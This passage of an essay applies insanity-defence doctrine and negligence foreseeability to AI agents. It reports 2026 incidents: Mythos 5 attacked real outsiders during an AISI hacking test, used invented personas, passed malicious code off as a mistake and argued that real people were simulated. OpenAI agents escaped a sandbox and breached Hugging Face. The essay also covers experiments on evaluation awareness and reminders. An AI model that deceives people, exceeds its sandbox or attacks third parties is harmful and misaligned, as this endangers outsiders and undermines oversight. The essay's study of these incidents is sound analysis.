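The Model Penal Code of 1962 contains a broader test. It excuses a defendant who, because of a mental disease or defect, lacks "substantial capacity" to appreciate that the conduct is criminal or wrong, or to "conform his conduct to the requirements of law". The defendant need not have lost all control or acted on a sudden impulse. The drafters preferred "appreciate" to "know" because a person can know a rule without grasping why it matters.

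Many American courts adopted this wording. It lost support after John Hinckley shot President Reagan in 1981 and a jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity. Congress then removed the "conform" part from federal law but kept "appreciate".

English judges have never treated loss of control as insanity. In 1927 a murderer named Kopsch claimed that his subconscious mind had directed him, and Lord Hewart dismissed "the fantastic theory of uncontrollable impulse". Since 1957 the partial defence of diminished responsibility has allowed English jurors to convict a mentally abnormal killer of manslaughter instead of murder, and impaired self-control can be enough. The defence applies only to murder.

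### R v Keal

Jonathan Keal needed an excuse based on loss of control. Around midnight on 26 September 2018, Keal, then 33, attacked his father, his mother and his 91-year-old grandmother with knives, scissors, a cricket bat and dumbbells. All three survived. When his father told him to stop, Keal said he was sorry and did not want to do it. He shouted to his mother that it was the devil, not him.

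Four psychiatrists agreed that Keal was psychotic and that he knew what he was physically doing, so only the wrongness limb was in dispute. Two of them thought he knew the attacks were wrong. One pointed to his apologies and said that a man who thinks he is obeying the devil can hardly believe the devil's orders are right. The other two thought he was too disturbed to form a rational understanding of right and wrong. One of them explained that a feeling of compulsion can come and go during an attack, so remorse does not disprove it. The jury convicted Keal of three attempted murders, and the judge sent him to hospital. If one of his victims had died, he could have pleaded diminished responsibility to a charge of murder.

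On appeal, Keal's barrister argued that a man whose delusion leaves him no choice is equally blameless whether or not he knows the act is wrong. The barrister also relied on the 1843 answer about delusions, arguing that if the devil really had possessed Keal, the attacks would have been the devil's acts.

The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments in 2022. The judges accepted that jurors must assess a defendant on the facts as he perceived them, but held that jurors must still ask whether he knew he was doing wrong. A defendant can know this even if he has no choice about what he does. The judges left reform to Parliament, noting that in 2013 the Law Commission had recommended a defence covering loss of control, after similar proposals in 1924 and 1953 had failed.

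The court's reading of "wrong" narrows the limb further, because a defendant who knows either that an act is illegal or that ordinary people would condemn it cannot rely on the defence. An AI agent that could state only one of these would therefore fail to establish the defence, as Keal did.

### Reciting a rule and appreciating it

Keal's apologies sounded sincere. Psychopaths, by contrast, can usually state moral rules correctly but seem not to care about them. Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by shallow emotions, manipulation and a lack of guilt. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who gave the classic description in 1941, thought psychopaths use moral words without experiencing what those words mean to other people.

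Psychologists have tested whether psychopathic offenders distinguish moral rules, such as not hitting, from conventions, such as not talking in class. Young children already do, saying that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. In 1995 James Blair found that psychopathic offenders failed to make the distinction and seldom mentioned the victim's welfare. They condemned both kinds of violation about equally, perhaps because they wanted to seem reformed. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed the advantage of condemning everything by telling prisoners in advance how many of the listed acts were moral violations. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores then distinguished the two kinds about as well as the others did.

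Sorting rules correctly is therefore poor evidence of appreciating them. The legal scholar Stephen Morse thinks severe psychopaths deserve an excuse because moral reasons don't influence them. The philosopher Heidi Maibom replies that they know enough to be responsible, and that not caring about other people is an ordinary part of being bad. Courts have mostly agreed with her. The Model Penal Code's insanity test uses the word "appreciate", but it excludes any abnormality that shows only in repeated criminal or antisocial conduct.

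If saying that an act is wrong proves so little, better evidence would be whether the prospect of harm changes what someone does when nobody is asking about it. Researchers can't ethically test this by giving a psychopath repeated chances to hurt a stranger, but they can test a model this way in a simulation.

### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring models' hacking skills and had deliberately given them internet access. In nine of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer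 refused, and AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In human trials, concealment is standard evidence that a defendant knew the act was wrong. Mythos 5 hid its identity and, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), passed off the harmful code as an honest mistake while trying to add it again. But deception is also normal in hacking exercises, so a model that thought the maintainer was part of the exercise might deceive him without believing this was wrong. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI was still unsure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

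Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI investigated this by editing the model's notes, a summary of the kind that software substitutes for a long record. The summary was made when Mythos 5 was about to submit the harmful code. The researchers first replaced wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 further pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real.

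With each version of the notes, the researchers let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns in some runs, while a simulator with no internet access supplied the responses. In other runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking, and did so in every run even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They point out that such an order would normally come from the user or the developer, and that a model might give it more weight there than in its own notes.

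An "attack" in these figures includes preparing one, so not every run included an attempt to harm anybody. More importantly, the answers and the attacks came from separate continuations of the same notes. Keal said sorry while attacking his father, whereas Mythos 5 gave its answer in one run and attacked in another.

The researchers partly closed this gap by questioning the model after every turn in the 25 runs with all 16 additions. As the task went on, the model answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although nothing it had seen supported this. That weakens the claim that it attacked while judging the attack wrong. The wrongness limb concerns knowledge at the time of the act, and the model's judgment seems to have been clearest earlier, before it resumed work.

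Other models showed a similar gap. Of the seven that AISI compared, six frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm a real person. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A defence lawyer for one of the other three that attacked could argue that the model was mistaken about who the maintainer was, which belongs to the nature limb, but a prosecutor could cite the same model's statement that a real person would be harmed.

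The researchers also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that the models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All 15 favoured the view that he was simulated, and Mythos 5 used such arguments most often. It argued, for example, that no genuine exercise would require an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer must belong to the exercise. This is circular because it assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. The argument also shows that the model could state the moral rule against attacking outsiders, since it used that rule as a premise to justify attacking one.

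Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, by which they mean reasoning towards whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task acceptably. They think this is likely, but they aren't certain because they lack detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

### A hundred scenarios, and suspicion of a test

AISI put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the July attack was a freak event. Each exercise began with notes on earlier failed attempts. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise.

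| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
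| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The right-hand column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found no way to proceed, and a more capable model with the same attitude might find one. OpenAI's later models attacked more often, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported in September. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of its runs it correctly stated that the responses to its commands were fabricated. Opus 4.8 often ran out of space for its record before the exercise ended, so its figure may be too low.

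Anthropic's models moved in the other direction. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, released after Mythos 5, hardly ever attacked. They also wrote far more often that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 per cent of runs. AISI therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic has improved its models' conduct or only their ability to notice a test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic attributes the change partly to better training.

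Awareness of being tested may be shaping models' choices more often. An online essay by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. Using readings of the model's internal activity, an AI judge found that this awareness shaped a choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The essay criticises Anthropic for not reporting whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

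### Reminders and momentum

Timing made a large difference in Anthropic's experiments. In September, while investigating the separate incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, Anthropic reran the model from points close to its harmful actions. It inserted a user message limiting the model to the systems named in the task. Without the message, the model never stopped.

The model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of reruns when the message was the last thing it read. The rate fell to 55 per cent when one turn of its own work followed the message, to 45 per cent after two turns and to 40 per cent after three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. Because the message was an order and did not mention harm, the experiment measures obedience at least as much as conscience.

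Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives figures from Anthropic's October assessment of the AISI incident, which tested whether awareness of possible harm would restrain the model. When Anthropic replayed the record from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note possible harm to real people, this fell to 13 per cent. From the middle of the attack onwards, the model stopped by itself in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent when the record made clear that the developers were real.

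Two differences between the experiments may explain the apparent conflict between the 13 per cent and AISI's finding that 16 additions changed nothing. Anthropic made its successful edit before the attack began, while AISI made its additions when the model was about to submit the code. Anthropic also put a concern about harm into the model's own reasoning, whereas AISI mostly added facts from which the model would have to infer that concern. Nobody has published an experiment that varies timing and content separately, so it is unclear which matters more.

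### Knowledge without control

These results could mean that Mythos 5 knew the attack was wrong and could not stop. The momentum effect makes this reading appealing, since the model's recent activity seems to lead it to cross a limit it would otherwise respect.

But the policeman-at-the-elbow test counts against calling the impulse irresistible, because a short message stops it nine times out of ten. When AISI put an order not to attack only in the notes, there was still no attack in 22 of 25 runs. If the newer models behave well because they suspect a test, they too can hold back when they think they are being watched. A defender could answer that stopping on command differs from stopping oneself, just as some people with an addiction can abstain only under supervision. The Model Penal Code's "substantial capacity" standard leaves room for that argument. But the records show little sign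 of a struggle against the impulse, and many of the attacking runs never mention harm.

In English law, the dispute would not affect the wrongness limb. After Keal, a defendant who knows that an act is wrong has no defence of insanity, however little control he has. An American court that still used the "conform" wording would consider the loss of control, but only if it resulted from a mental disease or defect. It is hard to see what would count as one in a model that is working as its developer trained it to.

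A developer that knows its agent can recognise a wrongful deletion and still carry it out cannot offer the agent's good judgment as a safeguard and has to supply a control from outside the agent. Anthropic's experiment suggests that repeating the limits immediately before each dangerous command would work better than stating them once at the start of the day. Even then, if the bookkeeping agent responded as Mythos 5 did, one wrongful deletion in ten would go ahead. For files that nobody can restore, a program that blocks the command would be much safer than a reminder.

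### Words without appreciation

Perhaps Mythos 5 resembles the psychopath and was only reciting words when it stated that the attack would harm a real person. The AISI figures fit this well, because the added facts changed the model's statements but not its attack rate, as one would expect if the harm meant nothing to it.

Anthropic's early edit is the best evidence on the other side. Writing words about harm into the model's reasoning cut the attacks from 83 to 13 per cent, which should not have happened if such words did not affect its conduct. But models tend to continue in the manner of the text before them, so a cautious passage might produce cautious behaviour whether or not anything in the model appreciates the reason for caution. The experiment cannot rule this out. Still, a person who became careful whenever they thought of a victim, for whatever reason, would not be a typical psychopath.

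Under English law, the psychopath's kind of knowledge is enough to defeat the defence. A model that could say its act was illegal would fail the wrongness limb, even if the words reflected no deeper understanding, provided that a court accepted them as evidence of knowledge. Australian judges, who ask whether the accused could reason with some composure about why an act is wrong, might be more willing to excuse the model, as might a court that read "appreciate" as requiring more than bare knowledge. Courts in different countries could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same record.

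Developers should test how an agent acts, not just whether it can say that an act is wrong. Once their notes contained enough facts, all seven models in AISI's comparison said that the attack would cause harm, so their answers did not distinguish Opus 5.5, which never attacked, from Mythos 5, which always did. Suppose the developer of the bookkeeping agent had approved it because it correctly answered a thousand questions about other people's records. That test would have shown only that the agent could give the right answers. To learn how it would act, the developer would have had to give it a stranger's folder and an instruction to clear space, and then watch.

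### Two trained behaviours and no single knower

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest instead that Anthropic's alignment training may have carried over well to direct questions and badly to long, difficult tasks. A developer trains a model both to give honest, considerate answers and to complete long tasks. Both kinds of training adjust the same weights, but neither guarantees that the answer the model would give if asked affects what it does when nobody asks. In that case, Mythos 5 may have judged the attack wrong only when someone asked, so it had no such judgment to override when it acted.

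This would explain why the gap depends on the wording of the question, and why a reminder works at first but loses its effect as the task continues. The main weakness is that AISI could not examine the training, so the proposed cause remains a hypothesis. It also does not fit every run. Depending on the model, in 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs the models reasoned explicitly about harm to real people or systems without being asked, though they often went on to claim that the target was simulated.

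People are inconsistent in a similar way. A driver who would agree, if asked, that nobody should read messages at the wheel may pick up his phone without a thought. Courts still treat him as one person, partly because he can ask himself the question. Researchers could look for the same ability in a model by asking it about the maintainer, leaving its answer in the record, and letting the task continue. If the attacks stopped, the judgment had probably been missing until someone asked for it. If they continued, the model would have attacked while its own condemnation was still in the record, and the comparison with Keal or with the psychopath would be much stronger.

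On present evidence, separately trained behaviours seem to be the best explanation of most of the results, though not of the runs in which a model raised the harm unprompted. This explanation is also the hardest to reconcile with the wrongness limb, which depends on the person answering in court being the one who did the act. A court would have to decide whether the answers or the actions showed the model's mind. The answers are clearer but were given in circumstances the investigator created, while the actions caused the harm but do not reveal a view about whether it was wrong.

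A court can still examine the developer, because one company produced both behaviours. If a bank's compliance manual forbade staff to mislead customers but its bonus scheme rewarded them for doing so, nobody would accept the manual as proof of what the bank wanted. For an AI agent, the equivalent of the bonus scheme is whatever the developer rewarded when it trained the model on long tasks, including whether a run that broke a rule to finish the job still earned a good score. Penrow Glazing's lawyers would ask for the training records, and whether the developer had ever compared what its agent said about strangers' files with what it did to those files.

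## Whether harm from an opaque system is foreseeable

The developer might hand over every training record and still argue that nobody could have predicted the deletion. This is the main objection to replacing a test of knowledge with a duty of care. As Bathaee warned, liability for negligence extends only to foreseeable harm, so the opacity that stopped Penrow Glazing from proving knowledge may also stop it from proving carelessness.

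Lawyers expect foreseeability to be central to the American suits over AI agents, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Korean journalist 정 (2026) in *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건*. They think a company could be liable if it knew of a danger and did too little about it, but that negligence may be hard to prove if even the developer did not expect the behaviour.

Courts dealt with similar arguments long before AI. They ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. The defendant need not have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen or how severe it would be.

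### The kind of harm and the way it happens

In 1951 the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Molten metal ignited floating cotton waste, which set the oil alight, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf, but the Privy Council held in 1961 that this did not make them liable for the fire, which was a different kind of harm.

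In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workmen in Edinburgh had left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, and a lamp fell into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, severely burning one of the boys, aged eight. The House of Lords held that the foreseeable risk of a child burning himself on a lamp was enough for liability, even though nobody could have expected an explosion.

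A company whose agent has done harm will compare its case to the *Wagon Mound*, and the victim will cite *Hughes*. Neither decision gives a rule for how broadly a court should describe a kind of harm, and judges have disagreed about it since. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), someone knocked a lid into a vat of molten liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal held that a splash was foreseeable but the chemical reaction that caused the eruption was not, so the worker lost. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council had left a rotten boat outside some flats, and it crushed a teenager who had jacked it up to repair it. The Court of Appeal thought the council could have foreseen only that a child might fall through the planks. The House of Lords described the risk more broadly, as injury to children meddling with the boat, and the teenager won.

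A Californian case from 2011, *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery*, is closer to the problem of opacity. A lorry driver had stopped beside a motorway for a snack when Cabral veered off the road, hit the lorry and died. Nobody established whether Cabral had fallen asleep or been taken ill. The California Supreme Court still upheld a verdict that put 10 per cent of the fault on the lorry driver, because drivers foreseeably leave the road for many reasons. By the same reasoning, a court need not know what happened inside an AI model to find that the resulting harm was foreseeable.

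### One deletion, three descriptions

The loss of Penrow Glazing's records looks more or less foreseeable depending on how much detail the description includes.

| Description of the harm | Foreseeable to the developer? | Foreseeable to the bookkeeping firm? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that can delete files destroys something valuable | Yes | Yes |
| An agent mistakes one owner's records for another's and deletes them | Yes, if reasonable testing would have revealed such mistakes | Probably, if it knew the agent could reach other owners' files |
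| An agent told to delete Penrow Glass's records writes that Penrow Glazing's folder is the client's and deletes the only copy | No | No |

*Hughes* rules out the most detailed description, since no accident is foreseeable in every detail. The broadest description is not much better, because almost any loss of data would fit it and the foreseeability requirement would exclude very little.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts offers a way to choose between the descriptions, because it limits liability to harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. If the firm was careless because it did not check who owned the files, the relevant risk is that the agent would delete the wrong owner's files, which is the middle description. Penrow Glazing would not have to show that anyone could have predicted the agent's remark about ownership.

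This approach also limits what the firm must pay for. Suppose the agent could not find a figure for a tax return, so it stole a password and broke into Penrow Glazing's server to look for it. Checking ownership before each deletion protects people from losing files, but it does not protect them from break-ins. The firm could reasonably argue that the break-in was a different kind of harm, like the fire in the *Wagon Mound*. Whether the developer could argue the same depends on what it had learned about its models by then.

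### What developers' own documents prove

Developers publish a good deal of evidence about the harm they expect, for example in system cards, the reports issued with models that describe each model's tests and known faults. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) traces that summer's attacks partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and says that earlier system cards had described both. Anthropic would therefore find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected a Claude model to behave like this.

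Anthropic could still argue that it did not expect the model to reach outsiders, because it believed the test environment had no internet access. But that belief was wrong because of an ordinary configuration error, and such errors are not opaque. A court could ask whether a careful company would have planned for one. Anthropic says it had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence.

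Experiments can also link a training method to a kind of harm, even if nobody can predict the particular act. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. None of the comparison models misbehaved to the same degree. Since Anthropic published this result, a developer that leaves many such environments in its training has had less excuse for failing to foresee that its model might attack someone, even if it could not predict the target.

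General warnings are weaker evidence. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI argues that the company knew of ChatGPT's dangers because it had spoken of human extinction. No one could learn from a warning about extinction that a chatbot will encourage a particular user to harm himself. A court that accepted such a warning as notice of every harm would be using the broadest description in the table.

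A specific warning can matter even when the risk is small. The owners of two ships damaged in the Sydney fire brought their own case, with different evidence, and won in 1966. The Privy Council concluded that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a slight but real risk of fire, and that there was no good reason to ignore that risk because stopping the leak would have cost nothing. A developer whose testers report one wrong deletion in 10,000 is in a similar position if a cheap check would prevent most of these deletions.

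### The disclosures of 2026

Incidents like the attacks of summer 2026 stopped being a surprise at different times for different companies, because an event that one company discovers internally gives its competitors no warning until it is published.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who had notice |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's agents hijacked accounts at Hugging Face and probed the site for weaknesses | OpenAI, if it noticed; press reports followed in September |
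| 20 July | OpenAI described a model that had escaped its sandbox (a sealed test environment) and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code | The public |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face | The public |
| 25–28 July | Agents in a UK AI Security Institute test targeted real people and organisations | AISI, from 28 July |
| 30 July | Anthropic disclosed three intrusions | The public |
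| 4 August | AISI disclosed its own incident | The public |
| 31 August | Anthropic published its early findings and new precautions for testers | The public |
| 16 October | OpenAI disclosed four more incidents | The public |

*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the July attack an "unprecedented cyber incident". An unprecedented harm can still be foreseeable, because a danger can be known before it first causes harm. According to Fortune (2026), one of the models involved had escaped from its test environment on other occasions, though without entering another company's systems. OpenAI did not say when. If those escapes happened before the attack and OpenAI knew of them, it had notice that the model could get out.

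The events in May could be more damaging. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) dates them to nearly two months before the main attack, and they involved the same victim. After discovering the attack, OpenAI investigated what the agents had done and why existing safeguards had failed, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The significance of the May events depends on when OpenAI's staff understood them. If they understood them at the time, the July attack repeated something they knew about. If they pieced them together only afterwards, a claimant would have to show that reasonable monitoring would have done so sooner.

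AISI's agents began to act against outsiders four days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* admits that the institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also says the behaviour was of "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". OpenAI's models had to break out of a sandbox, whereas AISI's had internet access from the start. But open access made an attack on outsiders easier, so this difference hardly excuses AISI. AISI had little time to redesign its test in those four days, but it had enough time to suspend it.

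By 4 August, three organisations had reported that agents in hacking tests had attacked outsiders. A company running such tests after that date could hardly call another attack unforeseeable. OpenAI's disclosure had already led Anthropic to search its own records, which shows that competitors read these reports and can act on them.

The bookkeeping firm learned much less from the same reports. The models in the reports had been working on hacking tasks with some safeguards off, and AISI said there was no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. A small firm could not have inferred from this that its agent would confuse two clients' names.

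Later disclosures often concerned older events. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of the October incidents critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Incidents that nobody had noticed cannot prove what OpenAI knew in July, but they may help to prove that its monitoring was inadequate.

### The suits over OpenAI's agents

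California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a claim against conduct that endangers the community. The state alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

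The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign after understanding it is close to recklessness, while missing it is at most negligence. This difference could matter even in a nuisance claim. When California judges held three paint companies liable in 2017 for promoting lead paint, they relied on a finding that the companies had actually known it was dangerous.

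OpenAI had not publicly answered the complaint when *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reported it. In July the company had said that the models got out through a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. OpenAI could argue that nobody can foresee an unknown flaw. The state could reply, as in *Hughes*, that it need not show that OpenAI could foresee the particular flaw, because the company was testing the models' ability to find such flaws.

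A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had filed its own suit in San Francisco on 29 September. The suit accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). That law covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a system or causes someone else's access, so proving that the harm was foreseeable is not enough. The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The nonprofit also cites the state's ban on the autonomy defence, but the ban does not remove the need to prove knowledge.

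OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". It can reasonably argue that it lacked knowledge. KQED points out that the models had instructions to hack but not to leave the test, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the nonprofit wants the court to order OpenAI to prevent further hacking. No court has yet decided what OpenAI knew, in this case or in California's.

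Other authorities are still investigating. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, is examining OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes 15 states' demand for answers from OpenAI. The states contend that the Hugging Face attack shows a failure to test responsibly.

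### Florida and the chatbot suits

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before any of these attacks became public. The state blames ChatGPT for suicides, violence and addiction among children. It alleges that the defendants "were aware, or should have been aware" of the danger, ignored their own scientists, and released one model without enough safety review. Its claims include negligence, gross negligence and strict liability. It also seeks penalties for wilful violations of a consumer law, which do not require proof of actual knowledge, because a company acts wilfully under that law if it knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

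On 28 September, Florida asked the court in Highlands County to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the motion cites the Hugging Face attack and several other incidents involving agents. Those incidents are weak evidence of what OpenAI should have foreseen when it released a chatbot years earlier. They are more relevant to the motion, because an injunction is meant to prevent future harm and a judge can consider everything known on the day of the hearing. A criminal investigation was already under way when Florida filed its civil suit, according to PYMNTS's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as Criminal Probe Continues*.

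Individual users have brought similar claims. Allan Brooks says that ChatGPT drew him into delusions although he had no history of mental illness. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) calls this "not a glitch or an unforeseen edge case". Brooks alleges that OpenAI cut short its safety tests and knew the product would cause psychosis in some users. If he can prove both allegations, he will not need to show that anyone could have predicted his own breakdown.

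In another California case, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines strict product liability with negligence. It adds a claim of negligent undertaking, which applies when someone takes on protecting others and does it carelessly.

AI companies have responded to lawsuits over chatbots by arguing that a model's output is speech protected by the First Amendment, and by invoking section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Companies can make either argument without denying that the harm was foreseeable. According to 정, it is unclear how these arguments would apply to an agent that breaks into a computer.

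### Other people and companies in the chain

Foreseeability does not make a defendant liable for harm that their carelessness did not cause. Several of the chatbot suits involve a crime by a third person. In one, a woman says ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* quotes her argument that the model let him produce authoritative-looking documents faster and in greater volume than he otherwise could have. She must prove that the product made this difference, even if he would have harassed her anyway. OpenAI said it was reviewing the suit and had suspended the accounts. In a Florida case, a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the university shooting that killed her husband.

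Courts often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, but not when the defendant was supposed to take care precisely to prevent such a crime. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from an island camp while their guards were allegedly asleep, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the guards could owe the yacht's owners a duty of care, although the boys had acted of their own accord. Lord Reid thought the boys' conduct had to be very likely, not merely foreseeable. This test is harder for the widow to meet than for Hugging Face, because few of a chatbot's users are planning a murder, whereas a hacking model that escapes is quite likely to hack another system.

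*Dorset Yacht* also weakens the argument that an AI agent's own decision breaks the chain of causation. Even if a court regarded the agent as a responsible actor, the company that was supposed to contain it could still be liable for failing to do so.

When several companies are involved, a court has to examine what each could have foreseen and prevented. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, before reaching Hugging Face, OpenAI's agent broke into a sandbox on a platform run by Modal and used it to launch the wider attack. To hold Modal or its customer liable, a claimant would have to show that the company in question had been careless and that reasonable precautions would have stopped the agent.

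The work was divided differently in the AISI incident. Anthropic had trained the model that took most of the unsanctioned actions. AISI had switched off the safeguards and opened the internet connection, and in some runs a mistake in AISI's instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. More than one careless party can cause the same harm. If the software project's maintainer had accepted the malicious code and its users had suffered losses, a court could have divided responsibility between the developer and the tester, as the jury did in Cabral's case.

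### Behaviour that investigators cannot reproduce

An agent may delete the folder once and then leave it alone in every rerun. This matters little if a separate program would have blocked the command, but it is a serious problem if Penrow Glazing complains that the firm's instructions were too vague.

Large numbers of reruns can help. Suppose the agent deletes the wrong folder 30 times in 10,000 with the original instruction and 10 times in 10,000 with a precise one. If the precise instruction prevents errors without introducing new ones, the probability that it would have prevented this deletion is

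1 − 10/30 ≈ 67 per cent.

That is above the 50 per cent a civil claimant needs. If the precise instruction had only reduced the errors to 20, the figure would be 33 per cent and the claim would fail, even though the firm had been careless. Courts are wary of relying on such figures alone, but an expert can make a much closer comparison with an AI agent than with most accidents, by repeating the same task under the same conditions.

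Sometimes nobody can rerun the task, perhaps because the developer has withdrawn the model. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, who could not prove whose shot had hit his eye. The California Supreme Court held each of them responsible unless he could show that the shot was not his. A court could treat a developer and a deployer the same way, but only if both had been careless and either's carelessness could have caused the deletion. If the developer had destroyed the records, an American judge could also let jurors assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable to the developer.

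### Whether liability discourages disclosure

If a system card helps to prove that harm was foreseeable, a company's lawyers may want it to be shorter. For example, Anthropic volunteered in its August report that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A claimant's lawyer could use this admission as strong evidence that harm was foreseeable.

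A company gains less by keeping quiet under a duty of care than under a test of actual knowledge. Silence still gives it some protection, even when other companies publish, because claimants must find out what reasonable tests would have shown, and competitors' reports may be their best evidence. The first *Wagon Mound* case shows more generally how incentives can affect whether foreseeability is proved. The wharf's owners had little reason to argue that fire was foreseeable, because their own men had been welding above the oil, and any carelessness on their part would have defeated their claim.

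Some rules protect people who investigate their own accidents. In California, a claimant cannot use improvements made after an accident to prove negligence, so a claimant could not use Anthropic's new monitoring as evidence that the old monitoring was careless. However, the state's courts do not apply this rule to strict product liability, and it does not cover admissions about the past. American aviation law goes further. The safety board that investigates air crashes publishes its conclusions about their causes, but victims cannot use those conclusions in a suit for damages, though they can use the underlying facts.

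A similar rule for AI incidents would be sensible. It would let claimants obtain the logs and test results but not quote a developer's published analysis as proof of fault. Legislators would also need to make reporting compulsory, since otherwise the companies with the most to hide could publish nothing. In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of withholding details of its incidents from investigators, which suggests that voluntary disclosure will not be enough.

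Publishing test results can also help a developer in court, because it gives notice to everyone who uses the model. The developer could argue that the bookkeeping firm should have added a check and ought to pay part of Penrow Glazing's loss, but only if the developer had told its customers that the agent confused similar names about once in 10,000 deletions.
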